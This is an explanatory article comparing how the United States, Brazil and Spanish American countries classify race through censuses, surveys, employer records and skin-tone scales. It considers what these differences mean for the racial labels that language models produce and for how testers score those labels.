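# Whose racial categories language models use in Latin America

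## How racial classification differs between the United States and Latin America

Racial classification means sorting people into groups that a society treats as races. Countries across the Americas have done this since colonial times, but with different groups and different ideas of who belongs in them. These differences matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people in Brazil or Colombia now use models trained largely on English text, much of it American. Any answer that calls a person Black, white or Latino uses some country's categories, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

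Elena is a hypothetical woman with one Black grandparent, one Indigenous grandparent and two white ones. She has light brown skin and loosely curled hair, and she grew up in Cartagena, on Colombia's Caribbean coast. She has filled in a recent census form in each of four countries.

In the United States, she would have answered yes to the 2020 census question on Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin. In a separate question on race, she could have marked several boxes, perhaps White, Black and American Indian, or written something under "Some other race". Acquaintances who knew about her Black grandmother might call her Black. In Brazil she would have had to pick one of five answers, most likely parda, the census category usually translated as brown or mixed.

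In 2020, Mexican census takers would have asked Elena whether she considered herself Afro-Mexican, Black or Afro-descendant, given her ancestors, customs and traditions. If she had said no and had not considered herself Indigenous either, the census would not have recorded a race for her, since the form has no box for white or mestizo (a person of mixed descent, usually Indigenous and European). On Colombia's 2018 form, she could honestly have chosen either the ethnic group for Black, mulatto, Afro-descendant and Afro-Colombian people or the final option, for people who belong to no ethnic group.

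Only the classification system changes in Elena's example. A classification system is a society's set of racial categories and its rules for who belongs in each. Comparing two systems means looking at four parts.

- The list of categories, including whether it has a place for people of mixed descent.
- The membership rule, which assigns a person to a category, for example by ancestry or by appearance.
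- Who does the classifying. It may be the person, a relative who fills in the form for the household, a census taker or an employer.
- How much the category matters in daily life. It can affect a university place or a voting district, or almost nothing.

*Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race?* (Telles and Paschel, 2014) compares survey answers from Brazil, Colombia, Panama and the Dominican Republic, using the sociologist Wendy Roth's term "racial schema". A racial schema is a set of racial categories and the shared rules for what they mean, how they rank and how to apply them to oneself and others. Roth studied Dominicans and Puerto Ricans who had moved to the United States and found that the schema they had grown up with did not match the one used there.

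### The United States

The best-known American rule for assigning race is hypodescent, which places people of mixed ancestry in the lower-status group among their ancestors. Its strictest form is the one-drop rule, under which anyone with any Black ancestor counted as Black. A light-skinned person who lived as white despite having such an ancestor was "passing", a term that implied deceit. Telles and Paschel point out that the idea of passing is somewhat foreign to Latin America, where a person with a Black parent can identify as something other than Black without anyone suspecting deceit.

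Hypodescent is a social rule, and the federal government's written rules differ from it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets standards for federal statistics, publishes them in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. Under the first version, issued in 1977, agencies had to record a person of mixed origins in the single category that best reflected how the community recognised that person. Since the 1997 revision, people have been able to choose more than one race.

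The current US definitions still rely mainly on ancestry. OMB (2024) defines White people as those with origins in any of the original peoples of Europe, and Black people as those with origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa. The American Indian category includes the original peoples of Central and South America, such as the Maya and Aztec. Hispanic or Latino is the exception, because a person can qualify through "culture or origin". No definition depends on a person's appearance, and OMB calls the categories socio-political constructs with no biological or genetic meaning. It prefers that people report their own race, but allows an observer to judge when they cannot.

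Hypodescent partly survived in how agencies counted the answers. OMB guidance from 2000 on civil rights enforcement directed agencies to count a person who marked white and one minority race under the minority race. The 2024 standard offers several other ways of counting, including an "alone or in combination" approach, which counts such a person in both groups.

The separate question on Hispanic origin is the part of the American system that works least well in Latin America. In 1997 OMB set five minimum categories for race and two for ethnicity, "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino", so a Latino could be of any race. Many Latinos saw no race on the list that fitted them and chose "Some other race", which Congress requires the census to include. Civil rights reports mostly avoided this problem because, as OMB describes the practice, agencies tabulated race only for people who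 were not Hispanic. These reports therefore count a Black Dominican and a white Argentine in the same category, although few people in either country would think of them as one racial group.

The 2024 revision replaced the two questions with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and gave seven categories equal status. White, Black, Asian, American Indian and Pacific Islander were already races in the 1997 standard. The revision added Hispanic or Latino to them, along with a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom the old standard counted as white. People may choose as many categories as they like, and Hispanic alone is a complete answer. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) attributes the change mainly to the growing use of "Some other race" among Latinos. It also reports that some researchers worry a combined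 question could conflate race with ethnicity and make statistics on Afro-Latinos less detailed.

As of late 2026, the new standard is officially in force but only partly in use. OMB (2025) confirmed that its provisions "continue to be in effect" but moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. Michigan Public reports that some agencies have changed their surveys while the White House reconsiders the whole revision. In May 2026 the Census Bureau halted plans to put the new question on its largest survey, the American Community Survey, and the bureau's 2026 field test used the old questions.

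In September 2026 the Census Bureau went further and proposed that the 2030 census not ask about race or ethnicity at all, on the ground that the count for apportioning seats in Congress should be "colorblind" (*Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). The Bureau could still collect race data through other surveys and government records, according to Contreras (2026) in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. Critics object that this would give officials more say over a person's race than the person has. The consultation drew nearly 150,000 comments before it closed on November 2, most of them opposed to the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

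American racial categories are less fixed than they look from abroad. The share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and Contreras cites the Census Bureau's view that better question design, coding and processing account for a substantial part of the rise. Still, officials use the categories to draw voting districts and enforce laws against discrimination, which gives both the state and citizens reasons to keep the boundaries clear.

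### Brazil

Brazil's census has a single question on *cor ou raça* (colour or race) and allows one answer per person. The national statistics institute, IBGE, published the latest results in *Censo Demográfico 2022* (2023).

| Category | Usual English rendering | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| parda | brown or mixed | 43.1% | 45.3% |
| branca | White | 47.7% | 43.5% |
| preta | Black | 7.6% | 10.2% |
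| indígena | Indigenous | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| amarela | yellow (East Asian origin) | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The Indigenous share for 2022 is 0.8% when it includes residents of Indigenous areas who first gave another colour or race but identified as Indigenous in a follow-up question. Between the two censuses, parda overtook branca as the largest category. The preta share has been growing for longer. It was 5% in 1991, half the 2022 figure, according to IHU Unisinos (2024), a Brazilian university institute.

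Brazil's statistics agency, IBGE, deliberately keeps the criteria for belonging to a racial category loose. People may consider family origin, skin colour, physical features and ethnicity, among other criteria, and IBGE accepts that they may understand the five categories in different ways. Census takers have been instructed since 1950 to record what people declare.

Parda is hard to translate partly because, for much of its history, the Brazilian census has used it for everyone who did not fit the other categories. The first national count, in 1872, had the categories white, pardo, black and caboclo, and divided the population into free and enslaved. In 1890 officials replaced parda with *mestiça*, for the descendants of Black and white unions, and used *cabocla* for people with white and Indigenous ancestors. From 1940 they counted both groups as parda. That year's census offered white,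 black and yellow, and officials coded every other reply as parda. In 1960 they also counted people as parda if they called themselves Indian but lived outside Indigenous settlements.

The current definition remains broad. Under IBGE's *Pessoas de cor ou raça parda (%)* (2023), parda covers anyone who declares it, and anyone who identifies with a mixture of two or more options, "including white, black, parda and Indigenous". The word "mixture" hints at descent, but the category implies no particular ancestor, and a person can choose it without mentioning mixture at all. Rocha, Guilherme and Marsico (2025), in *Heteroidentificação racial no Brasil*, similarly conclude that a pardo is someone who perceives themselves as the product of a mixture that may contain various elements. In the Amazonian states of Pará and Amazonas, where more than two thirds of people are parda, many have Indigenous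 ancestors, so "mixed-race Black" would be a poor translation there.

*Branca* (white) does not require purely white ancestry either. IBGE's *Estudo sobre critérios de acionamento das categorias de cor ou raça* reports a 2016 pilot test in Petrópolis and Volta Redonda, two cities in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Interviewers first asked for colour or race without offering options, and got answers for 1,190 people. Some respondents called themselves white while mentioning Black ancestors. One said that she had a foot in the *senzala*, the slave quarters, "but I'm white". The one-drop rule would classify her as Black, but her remark is ordinary in Brazil. Telles and Paschel note from earlier research that a considerable share of Brazilians who identify as white report African ancestry.

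The pilot also showed how far everyday racial terms differ from official ones. The open answers fell into 29 groups, and the most common were *branca* (36.2%), *parda* (20.9%), *morena* (16.0%) and *negra* (12.7%). Only 2.4% were *preta*, a word that some respondents found offensive because, they said, it is a colour for things. *Morena* is not a census category, and people who gave that answer were spread across all five official categories. Brazilian law and politics use *negra* for *preta* and *parda* people together. Of the respondents who called themselves *negra*, 78.1% chose *preta* from the official list and 19.9% chose *parda*. After interviewers read out the definition of *parda*, the figures were 67.5% and 29.8%. The sample did not represent Brazil as a whole, because IBGE had picked households that reported an *amarela* resident in 2010, but the shift is still strong evidence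 that a one-sentence definition can move people between categories.

### Spanish America

The countries of Spanish America share a colonial background but few racial categories. In the 17th and 18th centuries, colonial elites often ranked people in *castas* by their mixture of Spanish, African and Indigenous descent. Some free people of mixed race bought certificates of whiteness from the Crown. After independence, most of the new states counted race at least once. In *The politics of a datascape transformed*, the sociologist Mara Loveman shows that census officials from the 19th century onward tended to read the figures as proof that the nation was growing more uniform and whiter, which they considered progress.

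From the 1930s, and especially after the Second World War, race lost its standing as a scientific idea, and many governments dropped it from their censuses. Those that still recorded ethnic difference asked mainly about cultural traits and behaviour. These questions could identify Indigenous people but not people of African descent, who disappeared from the statistics. In the 1980s only Brazil and Cuba had a question that identified them, and Brazil's military government had removed its question in 1970. By the 2010 census round, nearly every country in the region had such a question or planned one. Loveman credits this change to Black and Indigenous activists, who worked with academics and international organisations and held up Brazil's statistics on inequality as a model.

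Governments that did not record race could still be concerned with it. Brazil's 1920 census had no race question, but the introduction to its results dwelt on the supposed whitening of the population more than any earlier one had.

Much of this history rests on mestizaje, the ideology that presents the nation as a product of racial mixture. Where it took hold, the mestizo came to be seen as the ordinary citizen, and Black and Indigenous people as the minorities who needed a separate label. But governments and intellectuals told the story differently from country to country. Telles and Paschel contrast Brazil's version, in which Black people and African culture were central, with Colombia's, which played down blackness and prized whiteness, and the Dominican Republic's, which treated blackness as foreign. Argentina and Costa Rica did not base their national stories on mixture, and Panama had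 formal segregation resembling that of the United States.

Recent census questions in four countries reflect these different paths.

| Census | Categories on offer | What the question appeals to | Where a self-described mestizo lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico 2020 | Afro-Mexican, Black or Afro-descendant (yes or no); Indigenous (yes or no, on the long form) | Ancestors, customs and traditions for the first; culture for the second | No category |
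| Colombia 2018 | Indigenous; Roma; two specific Afro-Caribbean communities; Black, mulatto, Afro-descendant or Afro-Colombian; none | Culture, people or physical features | "No ethnic group" |
| Peru 2017 | Quechua; Aymara; other Indigenous peoples; Black or Afro-Peruvian, with several colloquial terms; white; mestizo; other | Customs and ancestors | Mestizo |
| Argentina 2022 | Indigenous or of Indigenous descent (yes or no); Afro-descendant or with Black or African ancestors (yes or no) | Self-recognition or ancestry | No category, unless the person reports Indigenous or African ancestors |

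The census shows what share of the population is white in Peru, but not in Argentina, Colombia or Mexico. Only Colombia's census question mentions physical features. Argentina's question comes closest to the American rule that one Black ancestor makes a person Black. One Black ancestor is enough to answer yes, but the answer records descent and doesn't mean the person is considered Black in everyday life. Black activists in Argentina, Mexico and Peru started from a weaker position than those in Brazil, where, as Loveman observes, nobody doubted that a person could be both Brazilian and Black.

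Scholars who contrast Latin America as a whole with the United States usually say that in Latin America appearance counts for more than origin, intermediate categories are common and people can move between categories. This is broadly right. In the 2010 and 2012 surveys that Telles and Paschel analysed, skin colour was the strongest predictor of the race people chose in all four countries, but its strength as a predictor varied considerably. Among the people with the darkest skin, about 50% identified as Black in the Dominican Republic and 90% in Panama, with Brazil and Colombia in between.

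The same surveys undercut the old saying that "money whitens". Higher status was associated with identifying as mestizo in Colombia, with darker categories in the Dominican Republic, and with both white and Black identification in Brazil. It made no difference in Panama. Other research on Brazil has found people moving into darker categories, apparently in response to affirmative action and a new racial consciousness. The survey study did not include Mexico, Peru or Argentina, so it does not show which pattern, if any, holds there.

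### How language models learn

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes whole answers by repeating this step. Developers build a language model in two main stages.

The first, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next word, and after each error the training software slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The model learns words like "Black" and "parda" from how writers use them, since nobody enters definitions, and it generally learns common usages better than rare ones.

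Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers. Developers show the model examples of good replies, then reward replies that human raters prefer or that other models score highly using written guidelines. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, what tone to take, and when to decline, for instance when someone asks it to guess a stranger's race from a photograph.

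A vision-language model handles images and text together. One component converts a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. The model learns to link pictures and words by training on captioned pictures, so it can describe faces using the words that caption writers use for people. Image generators produce pictures from written descriptions, and most also learn from captioned pictures.

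People use all of these systems through prompts, which are the text or images they supply. A prompt may name a country, or its language may suggest one, but Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and Portuguese is spoken in both Brazil and Portugal.

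## Race as people declare it and race as others see it

Self-declared race is the category a person chooses for themselves. Ascribed race is the category someone else, such as an employer, an interviewer or a language model, assigns to them. The two often differ, even when everyone uses the same country's categories. A Brazilian clerk might declare herself parda on an official form, while one employer records her as branca and the next as parda. If a model classifies her as branca from her staff photograph, its label matches the first employer's record but not the second's or her own declaration. Anyone checking the model's accuracy must first decide which of these labels to compare it with.

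### What shapes the race people declare

Telles and Paschel analysed surveys from Brazil, Colombia, Panama and the Dominican Republic that recorded declared race and skin colour separately. Interviewers surveyed about 4,000 people in Brazil and 3,000 in each of the other countries, asking which racial category they considered their own. The interviewers also matched each person's face to one of 11 tones on a palette kept out of the respondent's sight. Telles and Paschel could therefore compare people of the same skin colour who differed in wealth, schooling or nationality.

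With each step darker on the palette, the odds of identifying as Black rather than mestizo (or parda in Brazil) more than tripled in Panama and at least doubled in the other three countries. The share of people with the lightest skin who called themselves white also varied by country, from about 80% in Brazil and Panama to 60% in Colombia and only 40% in the Dominican Republic. The estimate that half of the darkest Dominicans identify as Black is less reliable, because only about 4% of respondents fell into the three darkest tones and the paper elsewhere puts that share at just over 60%.

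Skin color is only part of appearance. In a separate survey of 919 Brazilians, having kinky hair lowered the odds of identifying as white rather than parda by almost 80%, about as much as being two steps darker on the palette.

To see how social status affects racial identification beyond skin color, Telles and Paschel estimated how a person in the middle of the palette would identify if they had low wealth and little schooling, and then if they had high wealth and a university education.

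| Country | Category | Low status | High status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | white | 12.3% | 20.8% |
| Brazil | parda | 82.6% | 70.6% |
| Brazil | Black | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Colombia | mestizo | 68.5% | 77.2% |
| Dominican Republic | mestizo or *indio* | 77.2% | 59.8% |
| Dominican Republic | mulato | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Panama | all categories | almost no difference | almost no difference |

In Brazil, wealthier people were more likely to call themselves white rather than parda, and more educated people were somewhat more likely to call themselves Black rather than parda. The evidence on schooling was weak in the main survey and stronger in the smaller one.

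In the Dominican Republic, educated people more often chose *mulato*, which acknowledges African ancestry, over *indio*, a traditional word for bronze skin that does not. Telles and Paschel suggest that many stopped short of "Black" because Dominicans have long reserved that word for Haitians. They trace Panama's sharper distinction between Black and non-Black to US segregation in the Canal Zone. These explanations are plausible, but a comparison of four countries that differ in many ways cannot really test them. Status also left most answers unchanged, shifting only about one person in five even in the Dominican Republic, where it mattered most.

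The interviewer's skin color could also affect the answer. When the interviewer had darker skin, Brazilians were less likely to call themselves white, while Panamanians and Dominicans were more likely to.

Declared race also changes over time. Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024), in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, analysed six surveys of 8,804 Brazilians between 2010 and 2023. The predicted share who identified as Black rose from 8% to 31% among people with medium skin and from 56% to 74% among those with dark skin. Most of the apparent shift from white to parda among light-skinned people disappeared once the researchers accounted for interviewers starting to rate people as lighter.

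The trend was similar at every level of education. If the people in a set of Brazilian portraits declared their race in 2010 and did so again today, the labels would probably be noticeably different.

### How employers see the same workers

Surveys of declared race cannot show how other people classify the respondents. Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, linked two sets of Brazilian government records to compare three measures for about 330,000 workers.

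- Ascribed race came from the reports that employers filed with the labour ministry each year from 2003 to 2015. The ministry gave no guidance on how to fill in the race field. Human resources managers told the researchers that firms rarely asked the workers, and usually judged from a photograph taken at hiring or asked the worker's manager.
- Self-declared race came from the electoral court, because everyone in the sample ran for office at least once between 2014 and 2024. Most stood for part-time seats on municipal councils, and most candidates lose.
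- Skin tone came from the candidates' official photographs, which software analysed pixel by pixel.

The researchers excluded Asian and Indigenous workers and mostly treated preta and parda as one non-white group. With workers split only into white and non-white, declared and ascribed race disagreed in 28% of 1.5 million yearly records. Counting preta and parda separately raises the disagreement to about a third. The next table, calculated from the paper's detailed figures, shows how employers recorded the workers in each self-declared group.

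| Worker's self-declared race | Employer recorded branca | Employer recorded parda | Employer recorded preta |
|---|---|---|---|
| branca | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| parda | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| preta | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Employers recorded fewer than a third of self-declared preta workers as preta. When they disagreed with a worker's own answer, they usually chose a lighter category, and the workers' skin tone does not explain this. Self-declared non-white workers whom employers recorded as white had darker skin, on average, than self-declared white workers whom employers recorded as non-white.

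Employers also disagreed with one another. In 23% of about 153,000 job changes by candidates, the old and new employers differed on whether the worker was white. The rate was almost identical among all formal workers in Brazil, so the disagreement is not specific to people who run for office. Among candidates who ran more than once, 16% changed their own declaration from white to non-white or the reverse.

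Sant'Anna and colleagues then estimated a "race function", which relates the chance that an employer records a worker as non-white to the worker's skin tone and other characteristics. Employers were 11 percentage points more likely to record a worker as non-white if the worker's skin was one standard deviation (a measure of spread) darker. But they recorded about 20% of the lightest workers as non-white and more than 30% of the darkest as white.

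At equal skin tone, workers who had been to university were about 10 points more likely to appear as white than workers who had not reached high school. Higher pay in a previous job and longer tenure had a similar effect. The saying "money whitens" describes this effect, though here it changes how others see a person.

The 10-point figure falls to about 3 points among workers in the same occupation at the same firm, and to 1.4 points when the comparison also holds declared race constant. The skin-tone measure is noisy and leaves out hair and facial features, so some of what looks like an effect of education could be a difference in appearance that the software missed. The direction of the effect seems credible, but its size is uncertain.

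University-educated candidates were also about 16 points less likely than the least educated candidates with the same skin tone to declare themselves non-white. This result and the finding that more educated Brazilians declare darker racial categories can both hold, because the studies looked at different boundaries. Sant'Anna and colleagues measured the boundary between white and everyone else, without holding wealth constant, while Telles and Paschel found the darkening at the boundary between parda and Black.

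Region affected how employers recorded workers' race far more than education did. Among workers with the same skin tone and schooling, employers in the South of Brazil were 58 points less likely than those in the North to record a worker as non-white. In the South, where many people descend from European immigrants, white is the usual category, and employers apply it to people with fairly dark skin. Testing whether a model uses "the Brazilian" category for a face therefore assumes that Brazilians agree on these categories more than they do.

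### What this does to a measured wage gap

The choice of label also affects measures of discrimination. In the Brazilian records, workers whom employers classified as non-white earned 14.8% less than those classified as white. The gap was 2.1% between workers of the same age, sex and education who held the same occupation at the same firm. Economists often take a drop like this to mean that differences in skills and jobs explain most of the gap.

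Sant'Anna and colleagues object that the comparison understates discrimination. If employers judged race entirely by schooling and paid less to everyone they saw as non-white, workers with the same schooling would all be seen as the same race. Comparing those workers would then show no racial gap, however severe the discrimination. Real employers rely much less on schooling to judge race, but the same problem arises to a smaller degree.

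Their alternative, the perception-normalised disparity, starts from skin tone and divides one effect by another:

perception-normalised gap = change in wages ÷ change in the chance of being seen as non-white

When skin is one standard deviation darker, wages fall by 2.6% and the chance of being seen as non-white rises by 11 percentage points. Dividing 2.6% by 0.11 gives a wage gap of about 23.5%.

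To see why anyone would divide, imagine 100 workers whose skin becomes one standard deviation darker while nothing else about them changes. Employers now see 11 more of them as non-white, and the average wage of the whole group falls by 2.6%. If the other 89 lose nothing, the 11 must bear the entire loss, which comes to about 23.5% each. (The paper measures wages in logarithms and reads the result as a percentage. An exact conversion would give about 21%.)

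The calculation is therefore valid only if skin tone affects wages solely by changing the race that employers perceive. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. It fails if employers pay darker workers less within the same racial category, or if customers and colleagues treat them differently. It also fails if skin tone is correlated with anything else that affects pay, such as schooling or region.

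The last condition is a serious problem for the 23.5% figure, which adjusts only for the year. Darker workers in Brazil are more likely to live in the North and Northeast and less likely to have been to university, so the figure surely includes differences unrelated to how employers perceive race. The same method gives 8.0% for similar workers in the same occupation and firm, which is easier to defend and still about four times the conventional 2.1%. Even that estimate describes only workers whose perceived race depends on their skin tone, so it excludes anyone every employer would see as white. Sant'Anna and colleagues present the measure mainly as a way to put gaps on a common scale and do not claim that it is a clean estimate of discrimination.

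Someone auditing a hiring model would also have to choose which measure of race to use. Before adjustment for jobs or schooling, the wage gap for these workers is 14.8% by ascribed race, 16.3% by declared race and 23.5% by the normalised measure. Freeman and colleagues likewise cite earlier research that found more inequality in Brazil by skin colour than by declared race.

### Could the mismatch be recording error?

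An obvious objection is that the 28% disagreement is mostly noise, because each worker has one race and busy employers made careless mistakes in recording it.

Sant'Anna and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the disagreements are recording mistakes. They cluster among workers with intermediate skin tones, whereas random mistakes would be spread evenly from light to dark. The rate of disagreement barely changes when the sample includes only firms with human resources staff, or only declarations and employer reports from about the same date. Employers' entries for gender also disagreed with the worker's own in only 2% of records, compared with 28% for race.

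The comparison with gender shows that employers did not fill in the whole form at random, but it does not show that they thought hard about race. New employees in Brazil have to show a work card that lists their gender but has no field for race, so employers could copy the gender but had to judge race themselves.

A stronger test combines several employer reports on the same worker and corrects statistically for random error. If random error were the only reason employers' reports differed from workers' own declarations, nearly all workers whom every employer saw as non-white would declare themselves non-white, and almost none of those whom every employer saw as white would. The gap between the two groups would then be close to 100 percentage points, but the corrected estimate is 66.

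Some of the 28% must still be error, but the paper's data cannot show how much. In the full employment records, differences between firms account for between a quarter and a third of the variation in recorded race, but these include differences in how carefully firms reported as well as in how they see people. A hasty judgement from a hiring photograph is also hard to classify. It may be careless, but someone has still looked at a face and assigned it a race, which is what ascribed race means.

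### Scoring a model's label

Sant'Anna and colleagues describe racial classification with a simple formula that also fits a language model. An observer turns the available cues, such as skin, hair, dress, speech and schooling, into a score, and records the person as non-white if the score reaches a threshold:

non-white if A(cues) + noise ≥ τ

A is how the observer weighs the cues, and τ is the threshold. Two careful observers can disagree because they have different cues, weigh the same cues differently or set different thresholds. For example, a woman knows who her grandparents were, but her employer may have seen only her face and her diploma. A model given only her photograph has even fewer cues, and training determines how it weighs them and where it sets the threshold. If its answer differs from hers, that alone does not show that either is wrong, because there is no true race apart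 from the rules people use to assign it.

Using the race a person declares is a good rule for addressing them, and censuses across the region also rely on declared race. But a model cannot tell from a face which race a person would declare, and even official data do not always record each person's own answer. In Brazil's census, as Freeman and colleagues point out, one member of the household answers for everyone. Declared race is also the wrong standard for some questions. A researcher studying whether employers discriminate needs the race that employers perceive, since that is what they can act on. Brazil's racial quotas for federal universities and public jobs use both declared and perceived race. Applicants declare their race, and panels then check whether their appearance fits.

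The right standard therefore depends on what the label is for, and a score means little unless the tester names the standard. In the Brazilian records, employers' choice of white or non-white matched workers' declared race 72% of the time, while labelling every worker white would have matched 55% of the time. A model that scored 75% on the same task would have done better than the employers, although 75% looks mediocre on most tests. These benchmarks apply only to this sample and these two categories.

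Some labels are still worse than others. Employers recorded only 1% of self-declared white workers as preta. If a model called a light-skinned man preta when he, his employers and his neighbours all said branca, it would be wrong by every standard used around him. Testers can allow for honest disagreement by collecting several labels for each person, including the person's own, and counting an answer as a clear error only when it matches none of them.

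The direction of a model's errors can show whose racial categories it uses. Brazilian employers recorded 43% of self-declared parda workers as branca and only 5% as preta. A model that followed the American one-drop rule would instead classify many of these workers as Black. It could have the same overall accuracy as a model that classified people as Brazilian employers do, so that figure alone would not distinguish the two.

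## Skin tone as a measure that crosses borders

Brazil's census has a category for white people and Mexico's does not, so official racial categories are a poor basis for comparing how a model treats people in the two countries. Skin tone may be a better basis, because anyone with a palette of skin tones can rate it in either country without deciding the person's race. Whether it can replace racial categories depends on how reliably people and software measure it and how much of race it leaves out.

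### Three scales

| Scale | Steps | Original purpose | Who usually rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | Predicting how skin reacts to ultraviolet light | Dermatologists, or annotators (people paid to label data) |
| PERLA | 11 | Studying inequality in Latin America | A survey interviewer, face to face |
| Monk | 10 | Covering the range of skin tones in the Americas | Annotators looking at images |

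The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to judge how patients would respond to treatment with ultraviolet light. Type I skin burns easily and never tans, while type VI never burns. The scale had four types at first, and the two darkest were added later to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. It still separates light skin more finely than dark. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only 42% of an ethnically diverse group fitted the standard definitions. An annotator also cannot tell from a photograph whether someone burns, and a computer-generated face has no reaction to sun at all, so AI testers who report Fitzpatrick types are only judging colour on a six-step scale.

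The Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America (PERLA) produced the 11-tone palette that Telles and Paschel's interviewers used. According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the colours came from photographs on the internet, and tone 1 is the lightest. Since 2010, interviewers for the Latin American Public Opinion Project (LAPOP), which surveys nearly every country in the region, have used the palette to rate respondents' skin tone. Wells (2026) reports in *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* that advisers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, recommended the palette in 2023 over the scale then in use because it separates lighter tones better.

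The main weakness of PERLA ratings is that each respondent gets only one, from an interviewer who has heard them speak and often seen their home. If interviewers see wealthy people as lighter, any link between tone and income partly reflects that bias. A research summary on VoxDev, a development economics website, describes a check using Mexican data in which software rated skin tone. Darker skin was still associated with less schooling and less social mobility, so interviewer bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Outdoor work could still explain part of it by darkening poorer people's skin.

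Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, designed his scale to capture differences in tone between and within racial groups. He has been a visiting researcher at Google, which promotes the scale for testing AI systems. Annotators compare the person in an image with ten colour swatches or shaded spheres. The number is a compromise, because raters struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart on an older chart that has 36. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that the swatches' reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, which is a problem for software that tries to match pixels to them.

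### Inequality by tone and by category

In 15 of the 25 countries that *Unveiling the Cosmic Race* (2022) covers, most people call themselves mestizo. The paper finds that broad identities like this hide large differences in skin tone, so an average for mestizos combines people whom employers and neighbours may treat quite differently.

*Racial and Ethnic Inequality in Latin America* (Telles, Bailey and colleagues, 2023), a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, compares schooling by declared racial category and by skin tone, using LAPOP surveys from 18 countries. Mestizos, or their nearest local equivalent, had the most years of schooling of any declared category in 14 countries, and white people did in only four. When people were grouped by tone instead, those with the lightest skin had the most schooling almost everywhere. Mestizos probably rank so high because educated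 people are more inclined to call themselves mestizo, a label with national prestige, while calling oneself white may appeal more to people of lower status. Skin tone is rated by the interviewer, so it doesn't depend on which label people choose.

Income shows a similar pattern. In the next table, 100 is the average 2012 income per household member among Colombians with a medium skin tone (5 on the PERLA palette).

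| Group in Colombia | Income per household member |
|---|---|
| Lightest tone | about 145 |
| Self-declared white | about 125 |
| Middling tone | 100 |
| Darkest tone | about 58 |
| Self-declared Indigenous | about 50 |

The lightest people are further ahead than white people partly because the lightest tone is one end of the palette, while "white" averages over several tones. Still, Colombia's census cannot show either group's advantage, because it has no white category.

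In a 2014 survey, Argentines with the lightest skin had incomes nearly 75% above those with medium skin tones, and those with the darkest skin had incomes about 25% below. When Telles and colleagues accounted for the mother's education, as a proxy for class background, the effect of skin tone changed by only about 2%. They acknowledge that one variable is a crude measure of class.

*Pigmentocracies* (Telles, Flores and Urrea Giraldo, 2015) compared eight countries and found that inequality by skin tone was more consistent than inequality by census identity. The lightest people had one to two more years of schooling than the darkest, even after adjusting for their parents' occupations. People whose parents had high-status jobs had two to three more years than those whose parents had low-status jobs.

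The categories are still useful despite these results. In the 2012 data, self-declared white people had the highest incomes in 14 of 17 countries, much as the ranking by tone would suggest. Tone also misses a good deal of Indigenous disadvantage, because a palette alone cannot show who is Indigenous. In Colombia, Indigenous people had lower incomes than people with the darkest skin. In Guatemala, close to 90% of Indigenous adults had no schooling or only some primary school, compared with about half of *ladinos*, the local term for non-Indigenous people.

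Panama and Honduras are exceptions to the usual link between darker skin and lower income. Black Panamanians have more schooling and better jobs than the country's majority, and are more likely to live in cities. Many descend from English-speaking West Indian migrants, who may have had an advantage in an economy built around the canal and foreign companies. Black Panamanians who do not descend from these migrants also do better than the majority, so migration is not the whole explanation.

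### How far raters agree

Schumann and colleagues tested whether people in different parts of the world use the Monk scale the same way. They photographed 19 people, whose skin tones together covered all ten shades, in good and bad light, and used Monk's own rating of each person as the benchmark.

The first raters were ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. For one person whom Monk had rated 6, the Indian photographers tended to choose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans shades 5 to 7. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because only three of 36 such comparisons were statistically significant and chance alone would produce about two.

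In the main experiment, trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated all 1,515 photographs, with five people in each country rating each one. Agreement within each country was high. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the people in the pictures, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But ratings differed systematically between countries. Both results held for 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs.

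Annotators can agree closely and still differ systematically by country. Suppose annotators in Ghana rate everyone one shade lighter than annotators in Hungary do. Each group agrees internally, and both rank people in the same order, but "Monk 5" means a different skin colour in each country. This error is a problem for a measure meant to cross borders, because hiring more annotators in the same country does not reduce it.

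Pooling ratings from all five countries brought the median within one shade of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least two annotators from each of five regions, especially for difficult images. They also suggest that developers who know where a system will be used may want annotators from that place. A mixed panel gives ratings that are comparable across countries, while local annotators are more likely to see a face as other people there do.

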